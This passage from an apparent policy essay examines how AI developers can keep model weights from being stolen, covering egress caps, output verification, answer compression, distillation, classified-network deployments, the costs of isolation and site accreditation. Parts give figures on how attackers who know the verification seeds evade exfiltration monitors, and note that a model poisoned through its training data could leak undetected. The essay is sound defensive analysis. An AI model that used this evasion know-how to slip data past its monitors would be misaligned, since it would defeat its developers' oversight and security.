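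Rinberg and colleagues measured the bound on four open models with up to 30 billion weights, using 500 real requests to chatbots. For the largest model, less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity remained available to a hidden attacker. At that rate, sending out a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one, or about 12 days with sixteenfold compression.

The sample of answers checked can be small. A service that emits a terabyte a day in 2-kilobyte answers sends 500 million answers a day. If 1% carried stolen data, checking a random 0.02% of all answers would catch about 1,000 of the bad ones every day.

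The bound holds only if the checking server and the records are sound, the attacker does not know which answers the server will check, and no data leaves by another route, such as the timing of messages. The check compares an answer with what the model itself would write, so it cannot catch a model that has learned from poisoned training data to leak information.

### False alarms

The paper gives its false-positive rate as less than 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract but as 10⁻²% (0.01%) in its list of contributions. Even the lower rate is a problem because the rule judges each token separately. If each honest token has a 0.01% chance of raising an alarm, about 5% of 500-token answers will raise at least one, and a run of 250 such answers will almost certainly include a false alarm.

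In a follow-up study, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found this problem in practice. They raised an alarm at the first token that the 2025 rule classed as dangerous. Over 250 answers, this produced false alarms on at least 98% of honest sequences for every model tested. The 2025 study had deliberately left open how to combine the evidence from many tokens.

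Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues describe a monitor that evaluates whole answers and accumulates evidence from one to the next. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, however long it runs. It raised none on honest traffic, and it detected attackers who did not know the seeds after a median of 6 to 14 answers.

Attackers who knew the seeds did better. On one 30-billion-weight model, the monitor missed a leak of 0.03 bits per token in every sequence of 250 answers. At that rate, a service generating 500 billion tokens a day would leak 1.9 gigabytes daily. Extracting the full model would take about a year and a half, and extracting the compressed one would take 33 days. A real service would produce far more than 250 answers, so the monitor might catch such a leak, but the experiment does not show that it would.

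The 1% guarantee also depends on requests resembling those used to calibrate the monitor. The 2025 study assumed that outside attackers choose their own requests, which could break the guarantee. An operator might have to recalibrate often, or calibrate separately for different kinds of request.

### Compressing answers to lower the cap

A cap can be lower if the legitimate answers are smaller. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways to shrink them. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-authored this study and both studies on verification, which means much of the public evidence comes from people close to one developer.

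The first method is lossless. Arithmetic coding with an ordinary small language model compressed chatbot answers to 18% of the size they take up when stored at 17 bits per token. An adapter, a small file of extra weights that suits the model to one topic, halved this to 9%. Earlier work with language models reached about 10%, but on Wikipedia articles.

In the second method, the model is asked to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible, and the rewrite is then compressed. This reduced the ratio to between 0.03 and 0.04 on competition mathematics problems. The user gets the rewrite instead of the original answer, and the study did not test whether it explains things as clearly.

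In the third method, a small model outside the boundary attempts the problem and generates ten yes/no questions about its own work. The strong model answers them, and the small model revises its solution. The inner side can run the same small model to reproduce the questions, so they don't have to cross the boundary and only the ten one-bit answers leave.

| Treatment of the answers | Size compared with the original | Daily output of a 1 TB service | Time to send 1 TB of weights | Time after sixteenfold compression |
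|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 TB | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
| lossless, ordinary small model | 0.18 | 180 GB | 5.6 days | 8 hours |
| lossless, with adapters | 0.09 | 90 GB | 11 days | 17 hours |
| brief rewriting | about 0.03 | 30 GB | 33 days | 2 days |
| ten yes/no answers | 0.0006–0.004 | 0.6–4 GB | 250–1,670 days | 16–104 days |

The method in the last row is not yet a usable service. On problems that the strong model could solve and the small one could not, ten answers from the strong model let the small model solve 23% to 72% of the problems in the easier sets and 7% to 38% in the harder ones. Much of that gain came from the small model checking its own work. On one set of school mathematics problems, it solved 19% when it answered its own questions and 23% when the strong model answered them. The strong model also had the correct solution, which it would not have in real use.

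The lossless method is closer to practical use, but the models on both sides must calculate identical probabilities. The rounding differences that complicate verification can make an answer impossible to restore.

Compression also helps an attacker, who gains more by shrinking the weights sixteenfold than the owner gains by shrinking the answers elevenfold. Rinberg and colleagues expect weights to be harder to compress than text, though they note that other researchers are working on weight compression.

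The gains from lossless compression and verification do not multiply, because hidden data lies in the choice of tokens, which lossless compression leaves unchanged. For the large service, an attacker who fills the link without trying to avoid detection needs 11 days if the service uses compression with adapters. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs 200 days if it uses verification. Using both methods covers both attackers, but does not raise the hidden attacker's time to 2,200 days.

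### Would anyone notice?

The one-day estimate for a large service assumes that the attacker takes its entire output. Customers would then receive no answers all day, and somebody would surely investigate. Greenblatt argues that an attacker could therefore use only a small share of the traffic, since customers would also notice if their answers became strange. At 1% of the traffic, the theft would take 100 days.

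This reply works for a link that is always busy, but most links have spare capacity. If a service averages a terabyte a day and sets its cap at twice that to cope with busy hours, an attacker could send an extra terabyte a day without disrupting any answers. If the staff of a research enclave work eight hours a day and its link carries 10 kilobytes a second, an attacker could send 576 megabytes a night during the idle hours, and all the compressed weights in 109 nights.

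The owner can close much of this gap by releasing only answers to recorded requests. The attacker would then need accomplices to send requests from outside. To obtain 1% of a terabyte a day, they would have to request 5 million answers daily, which is hard to do discreetly.

Detection also helps only if someone can react in time. At full speed, an attacker could send the compressed model out through the large service in an hour and a half, and staff could easily spend that long treating the outage as a technical fault. The cap has to be low enough that even a theft the attacker doesn't try to hide takes longer than the owner needs to find it and cut the connection.

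### Caps at several sites

A developer with ten data centres can cap each one separately. If each is allowed to send out 100 gigabytes a day, a thief who has broken into only one needs ten days instead of one. But every site that runs the model has a full copy, so a thief who controls all ten can take a different tenth from each and finish in a day. Separate caps are most useful if the sites also have separate administrators and software, so that one break-in does not give access to all of them.

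By the same reasoning, a developer could put a strict output cap on its most capable model and a looser one on the rest. Rinberg and colleagues sketch such an arrangement, in which the strongest model gives only yes/no answers to a weaker model that writes the text. They add that this would help little if every model above a certain size is extremely dangerous.

### Imitation without the weights

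An egress limit does little against distillation, in which a rival trains an imitation on the model's answers. A million answers are about 2 gigabytes, or 0.2% of what the large service outputs in a day. Verification doesn't detect distillation either, because all the answers are genuine.

A rival that trains a copy on the model's collected answers has to pay for the training, and the copy may lack abilities that those answers did not show. The developer can look for accounts that collect answers in bulk and can withhold the model's intermediate reasoning. But these measures depend on recognising suspicious customers, which is the kind of judgement an egress limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

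A research enclave with no outside customers is better protected, because an imitator would first have to get onto the developer's internal network. Sending out the million answers at 10 kilobytes a second would then take more than two days, even using the whole allowance.

An intruder may also use the model on the developer's computers instead of stealing the weights. Greenblatt considers this much less harmful than theft, since the developer can still discover the intruder and end the access. An output cap limits how much the intruder can take from such a session, but the intruder may want only a short answer.

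### What a cap protects

The table below shows how long an attacker would need to send out various assets through an output capped at 10 kilobytes a second if they used all of that capacity. The sizes are illustrative.

| Asset | Size | Time to leave | Does the cap protect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model's weights | 1 TB | 1,157 days | yes |
| The same weights, compressed sixteenfold | 62.5 GB | 72 days | only if someone notices within weeks |
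| Weights of a small model | 10 GB | 12 days | only if someone notices within days |
| A million answers for training an imitation | 2 GB | 2.3 days | hardly |
| An adapter trained on private data | 200 MB | 5.6 hours | no |
| The code used to train the model | 100 MB | 2.8 hours | no |
| A description of a new training method | 20 KB | 2 seconds | no |
| A 256-bit encryption key | 32 bytes | 3 milliseconds | no |

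Lowering the cap does not protect the items in the last few rows. At 1 kilobyte a second, the description of the training method would take only 20 seconds to send. Verification slows it more, but the enclave could still send it in under 20 minutes, because at the 0.03 bits per token that the newer monitor missed, the description would fit into about 5,300 answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that even rates this low do not protect small secrets.

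An egress limit is therefore much more useful to a developer that fears someone else running its most capable model than to one whose main advantage is a training method. The second developer gains little from the limit and has to rely on restricting who knows the method.

The two kinds of asset are linked, because a small secret can unlock a large one. If an attacker sends out the key to one of the encrypted drives that carry weights between enclaves, and an accomplice steals the drive, they have the whole model, even though only 32 bytes left through the capped output. Like the navy's encryption key, a drive's key is safest in a device that never reveals it.

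## What isolation costs an AI developer

Several frontier models already run on networks closed to the internet. The US government isolates these networks to protect its own secrets, but running models on them is the closest thing AI companies have to practical experience of isolation.

### Frontier models on classified networks

Anthropic's model Claude reached classified US networks through a 2024 deal in which Palantir and Amazon Web Services hosted it on their platforms, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon and Microsoft both operate cloud regions for classified work that have no connection to their public services. In May 2024 Microsoft said it had installed GPT-4 in one of its classified regions for US intelligence agencies.

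In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer and move the machine to a classified network. The weights of the o3 model arrived in May. An OpenAI representative brought them in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security, according to Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), as quoted by van der Weij. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, which three national laboratories share for work such as studying how plutonium ages.

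On February 27, 2026, the US Department of Defense agreed with OpenAI to use the company's models in classified environments. On May 1 it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported. These cover networks at Impact Level 6, which handle Secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for more sensitive networks.

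A developer can have an agreement before its model is running. In May, Breaking Defense (2026) reported that some of the eight companies were under contract while others were still settling the details. When OpenAI made its February deal, it was not yet on the Amazon cloud the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*.

### Whose secrets the networks protect

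Governments built these networks to protect their own data. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue for air-gapped AI on the same grounds in *Securing Intelligence*, an MIT Lincoln Laboratory report. They warn that a cloud provider can see everything its customers ask, and that sensitive material can leak through it. The War Department's announcement of the May agreements, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, does not mention protecting the developers' weights.

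OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company will run its models only in the cloud so that it can operate its own safeguards and keep the models out of autonomous weapons. It does not mention theft of the weights.

A barrier that keeps intruders away from secret documents also keeps them away from model weights stored on the same network. But it doesn't protect copies of the weights stored elsewhere. OpenAI was selling access to o3 when it sent the weights to Los Alamos, so it was also running the model on servers that customers could reach over the internet. A thief would try those servers first. The first premise of the argument for isolation, that the weights exist only on the isolated network, was therefore false from the start.

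The developer also has less control on someone else's network. The government chooses who gets a clearance, and the cloud provider chooses who maintains the machines. Guards at the boundary screen for government secrets by checking for classification markings and code names, which a file of weights does not have. A strict guard would still reject a terabyte of data in an unknown format. But the network's owner would have to set an egress limit specifically to stop someone from leaking the weights slowly through permitted messages, and none of the public announcements mentions such a limit.

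A developer may also want to prevent misuse by the customer. It can monitor an ordinary cloud service for prohibited uses without leaving its own offices, but on a classified network it has to put people inside or persuade the government to release records of what users asked. OpenAI plans to send cleared engineers and involve cleared safety researchers. It also intends to keep updating its classifiers, the programs that detect prohibited uses, so it will need an approved way to bring each update into the network.

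### Delays and missing functions

Publicly reported delays range from four days to more than half a year. A Defense Department official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, but the report does not name the network. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that ChatGPT went through months of security testing before the department approved it for unclassified work.

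A model delivered by hand can be out of date before anyone uses it. At Los Alamos, o3 launched seven months after the first announcement and about three months after the weights arrived in a briefcase. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before the laboratory announced that o3 was running.

Removing a model also takes time. The department turned against Anthropic in February 2026, after the company insisted on contract terms barring its models from mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons. Scientific American reported at the time that replacing Claude on classified networks could take months. On September 10, Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said the move away from Anthropic was about 90% complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Some of the delay was probably unrelated to isolation,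 because contractors had built Claude deeply into their own software.

One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official was describing GenAI.mil, the War Department's AI portal for unclassified work, and complained that it offered no way to call the models from other software or build agents, and no access to email. The department had said in its May announcement that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the portal, so the official may have meant more capable agents than the portal allows.

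The twelvefold difference is therefore one person's estimate for a network that is not isolated, and it mainly reflects which functions the department had approved. Isolated networks probably have the same problem, since someone has to approve and import every useful addition, but nobody has published a comparable figure for an isolated network.

### Training and research

A developer that isolates its own work faces problems that a government customer avoids. A customer such as Los Alamos only needs a finished model to answer questions, while the developer has to train the model, study it and build the next one.

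Training across several sites would suffer most under the SL5 draft, because large updates would have to travel between weight enclaves on drives. If a training step takes 10 seconds, sites that ordinarily combine their updates after every step, or 8,640 times a day, would combine them only once a day with a daily courier. Researchers have developed methods that let sites work separately for hundreds of steps, but a daily courier would require them to work separately for thousands.

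Thiergart and colleagues suggest daily exchanges only as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Otherwise, the developer needs a single site with enough land and electricity for the whole training run.

Responding to security alarms also becomes expensive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) notes that ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the traffic inside a training cluster, and that the cost of lost computing time complicates any decision to stop and investigate. Stopping a cluster of 100,000 AI chips for a day wastes $4.8 million if each chip costs $2 an hour to run. After several false alarms, managers may hesitate to stop the cluster for a real one.

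Some of the research that needs the weights is hard to plan in advance. A researcher who studies a model's internal workings might try 40 small changes to a program in a day. If every change needs two hours of testing and signing before it can enter the enclave, the researcher can try only four a day, and a week's work takes ten weeks. Much of this research aims to find out whether a model is safe, so the delay would slow work that matters to the public.

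Researchers could develop their tools on a weaker model outside the enclave and bring in only the finished version. AI could also review the code faster than people, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers can write code to mislead an AI reviewer.

Isolation also disrupts everyday programming, since programmers are used to downloading libraries as needed and using AI assistants that run on another company's servers. At the second-highest of the five levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define for protecting research ideas, a developer would have to ban these outside assistants. It could run its own inside the network instead, but the switch would be a small loss for a leading AI company and a large one for its suppliers.

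### Customers

A developer that sells access to its best model cannot put the only copy on a network that customers cannot reach. RAND's secure inference centres would not suit most customers either, partly because the centres' software is fixed, while a commercial service may change its model and safeguards every few weeks.

Isolation costs a developer much less if it does not sell its best model. The America First Policy Institute argues that the most capable models are already undisclosed and available only to company staff. If so, a developer could isolate those models and keep selling weaker ones from connected servers. However, it could not quickly release an isolated model in response to a competitor's release. Releasing the model would also put copies of it on connected servers, so isolation would protect the weights only until release.

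### Staff

The SL5 draft divides a company's jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company rescreens them every 13 to 18 months, most often for those at the highest level. Staff at the third level and above have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside jobs. The people with the most access also accept restrictions on what they can do after they leave.

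A company that recruits around the world would find some of this hard to apply. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, or whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow a company to monitor its employees as closely as they propose.

Protecting ideas as well as weights is far more burdensome. At the highest level that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, nobody works on the protected ideas from home, travel is restricted and staff may have to live on site. Nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, although AI researchers often need to combine findings from several areas. The rules allow no exceptions, even when a critical system is down.

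A developer can isolate its weights without accepting all of this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a company could reasonably choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its ideas if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

### Building before the decision

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch on full protection within six months of deciding to. It plans to do the slow work in advance, including shielded buildings, a pool of screened staff and chips with the right security features, and to leave the disruptive rules until a company needs them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say construction and accreditation at their highest level can take years.

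A company would therefore have to pay for protection it might never use. But building it early should still cost less than converting a finished site. According to IAPS, security features are simpler and cheaper to include in a data centre's original design, and some are impossible to add later.

If a company decides to isolate a model on the day it discovers how capable the model is, the weights also remain exposed on the old network for the six months the switch takes. If training takes four months, the company would have to decide at least two months before training begins to finish the switch by the time training ends. Earlier versions would still be exposed during training, so the safest course is to finish the switch before training starts.

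### The case for isolation

People who think only isolation can work point to the attacker's resources. A connected developer has to defend thousands of machines, accounts and suppliers, without a serious mistake, against a group as large and well funded as the one the SL5 draft assumes. IAPS notes that Chinese state hackers have stayed undetected inside critical US networks for months or even years. AI agents that can take over a well-protected simulated network unaided make defense even harder.

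A theft of weights cannot be undone, so an occasional failure that would be acceptable in other kinds of security may be unacceptable here. In a hypothetical example, a connected developer with a 20% chance of losing its weights each year would have only about a 33% chance of keeping them for five years. If isolation cut the annual risk to 3%, that chance would rise to about 86%.

The argument is most convincing about physical limits on outgoing data, because they keep working after an intruder has defeated every other defense. It is less convincing that isolation would succeed, since isolated networks have been breached before and IAPS says foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems.

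### The case against it

One objection is that people will get around the rules. Officials who can do four hours' work in 20 minutes on their own computers have a strong reason to take work home. After Manning's leak, the Pentagon left some of its Secret computers able to write to discs because units needed to do so, and sailors hid a satellite antenna on a warship to get Wi-Fi. An AI researcher under pressure to finish before a rival might keep an unauthorised copy of the weights on a more convenient machine, which would defeat the purpose of the isolation.

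Competition could lead an AI developer to give up isolation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. If isolation slows a developer's research by a quarter, then after two years it has made 18 months of progress and is six months behind. At that rate, it needs about 1.7 times as much computing power as an equally skilled rival without isolation to get the same result.

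The gap between an isolated developer and its rivals would be smaller if the developer could learn from their published work. But if the gap grew, the most capable model would eventually belong to a company that had not isolated its networks, and isolation would then protect a model that was no longer the one thieves most wanted. This seems the strongest argument against a single company isolating itself, though it would be much weaker if every leading developer had to follow the same rules.

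Others doubt that any private company could stop a determined state. RAND defines its security levels cautiously. A Level 4 system "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading state hackers, while a Level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of their top-priority ones. Thiergart and colleagues, who also have doubts about private vetting and poisoned data, leave open whether suitable chips will be ready in time.

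Isolation may still be worth the effort, even though these gaps mean nobody can promise it will succeed. A state that has to recruit two employees and smuggle out a drive faces more cost, delay and risk of exposure than one that can copy the weights over the internet. It might also succeed only once, rather than steal every new model.

### Evidence that could settle it

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that security experts largely agreed on these facts. Their study drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 20 participants, half of whom took part remotely in their own time. The experts generally did not dispute the need for strong security or its cost, but they disagreed about whether the benefit was worth it. Most people from the intelligence world considered physical measures such as shielded rooms essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary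 or worth the money. The study concerned research ideas, so its participants might have been more favourable to isolating weights, which are easier to confine.

A test could change minds on both sides of the debate over isolation. A developer could create a file of random data as large as its best model, store it as it stores the real weights, and invite government testers to steal it. The testers could use secret hacking tools and place people among the staff. The claim that only isolation works would be much weaker if they failed for a year against a well-defended connected network. If they repeatedly succeeded against an isolated one, whatever its owner changed, people who call defence against such attacks unrealistic would have a good case. The SL5 draft calls for tests of whether data can be smuggled out, but lets the company decide how often to run them.

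A different trial is needed to test whether staff would tolerate isolation. A company could put one research team in an enclave for six months and compare its output with a similar team's outside. It should also count requests for exceptions and search for unauthorised copies. A 10% loss of output and no unauthorised copies would undermine the prediction that isolation cannot last, whereas a 50% loss would support it.

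Scientists at the national laboratories have worked on classified networks for decades, so their experience offers some evidence of how isolation affects technical work. Unlike AI developers, though, they do not usually have to release a product before a competitor does.

### Who could accredit a private site

The SL5 draft has companies certify their own sites, whereas government officials approve links between American classified networks. An AI company has several options between these two, each with a different weakness:

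| Who accredits the site | Advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The company | quick, and no outsider has to see the site | the company loses money if it fails itself |
| A private auditor | some independence | no secret threat reports and no state-level testers |
| An agency that has a classified contract with the company | experienced inspectors and an existing process | its rules protect government secrets, not weights |
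| A new public scheme | could be designed for weights | needs a standard, funding and legal authority |

A private auditor would first need a standard to audit against. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training sites. Among other gaps, they do not adequately cover checkpoints, the partly trained copies that a developer saves during training. The foundation suggests adding AI-specific requirements to NIST's existing catalogue, as the SL5 draft does. Even with a good standard, the developer would be paying the auditor, and the auditor's staff would also know how the site is protected.

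Accreditation through a classified contract would give a company access to government vetting and inspectors. Thiergart and colleagues mention such contracts as one way to overcome the limits of private screening. But the company would need a sponsoring government agency, and its foreign researchers might lose access to their own laboratory.

Isolation would also make an AI developer more dependent on a customer if that customer accredits its data centres. After a dispute with Anthropic, the Defense Department designated the company a supply chain risk, and the two are now in court. If the department had accredited Anthropic's data centres, it could also have threatened to withdraw that approval. A developer would be safer with an accreditor that does not buy its models.

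IAPS recommends that NIST work with the NSA's AI Security Center, other agencies and industry to write a standard for AI data centres. Someone else would still have to do the inspections. One possibility is to license private laboratories to do them, as the Common Criteria system does for products. The NSA could supply the testers for the highest level.

Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, provides for voluntary government testing of the most capable AI models and orders a classified process for measuring their hacking abilities, according to the America First Policy Institute. This arrangement might be a starting point for a new scheme, but it does not cover the buildings and networks where the models are kept.

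Any outside accreditor would also have to depart from the rules for military links, which require advance permission for every change to an approved device, because an AI developer may change its training code several times a day. The accreditor could instead approve the company's procedure for testing and signing code, then make unannounced visits to check that staff follow it. It would also have to inspect the site before the company switched on full protection, because a year-long inspection would make the six-month target impossible.
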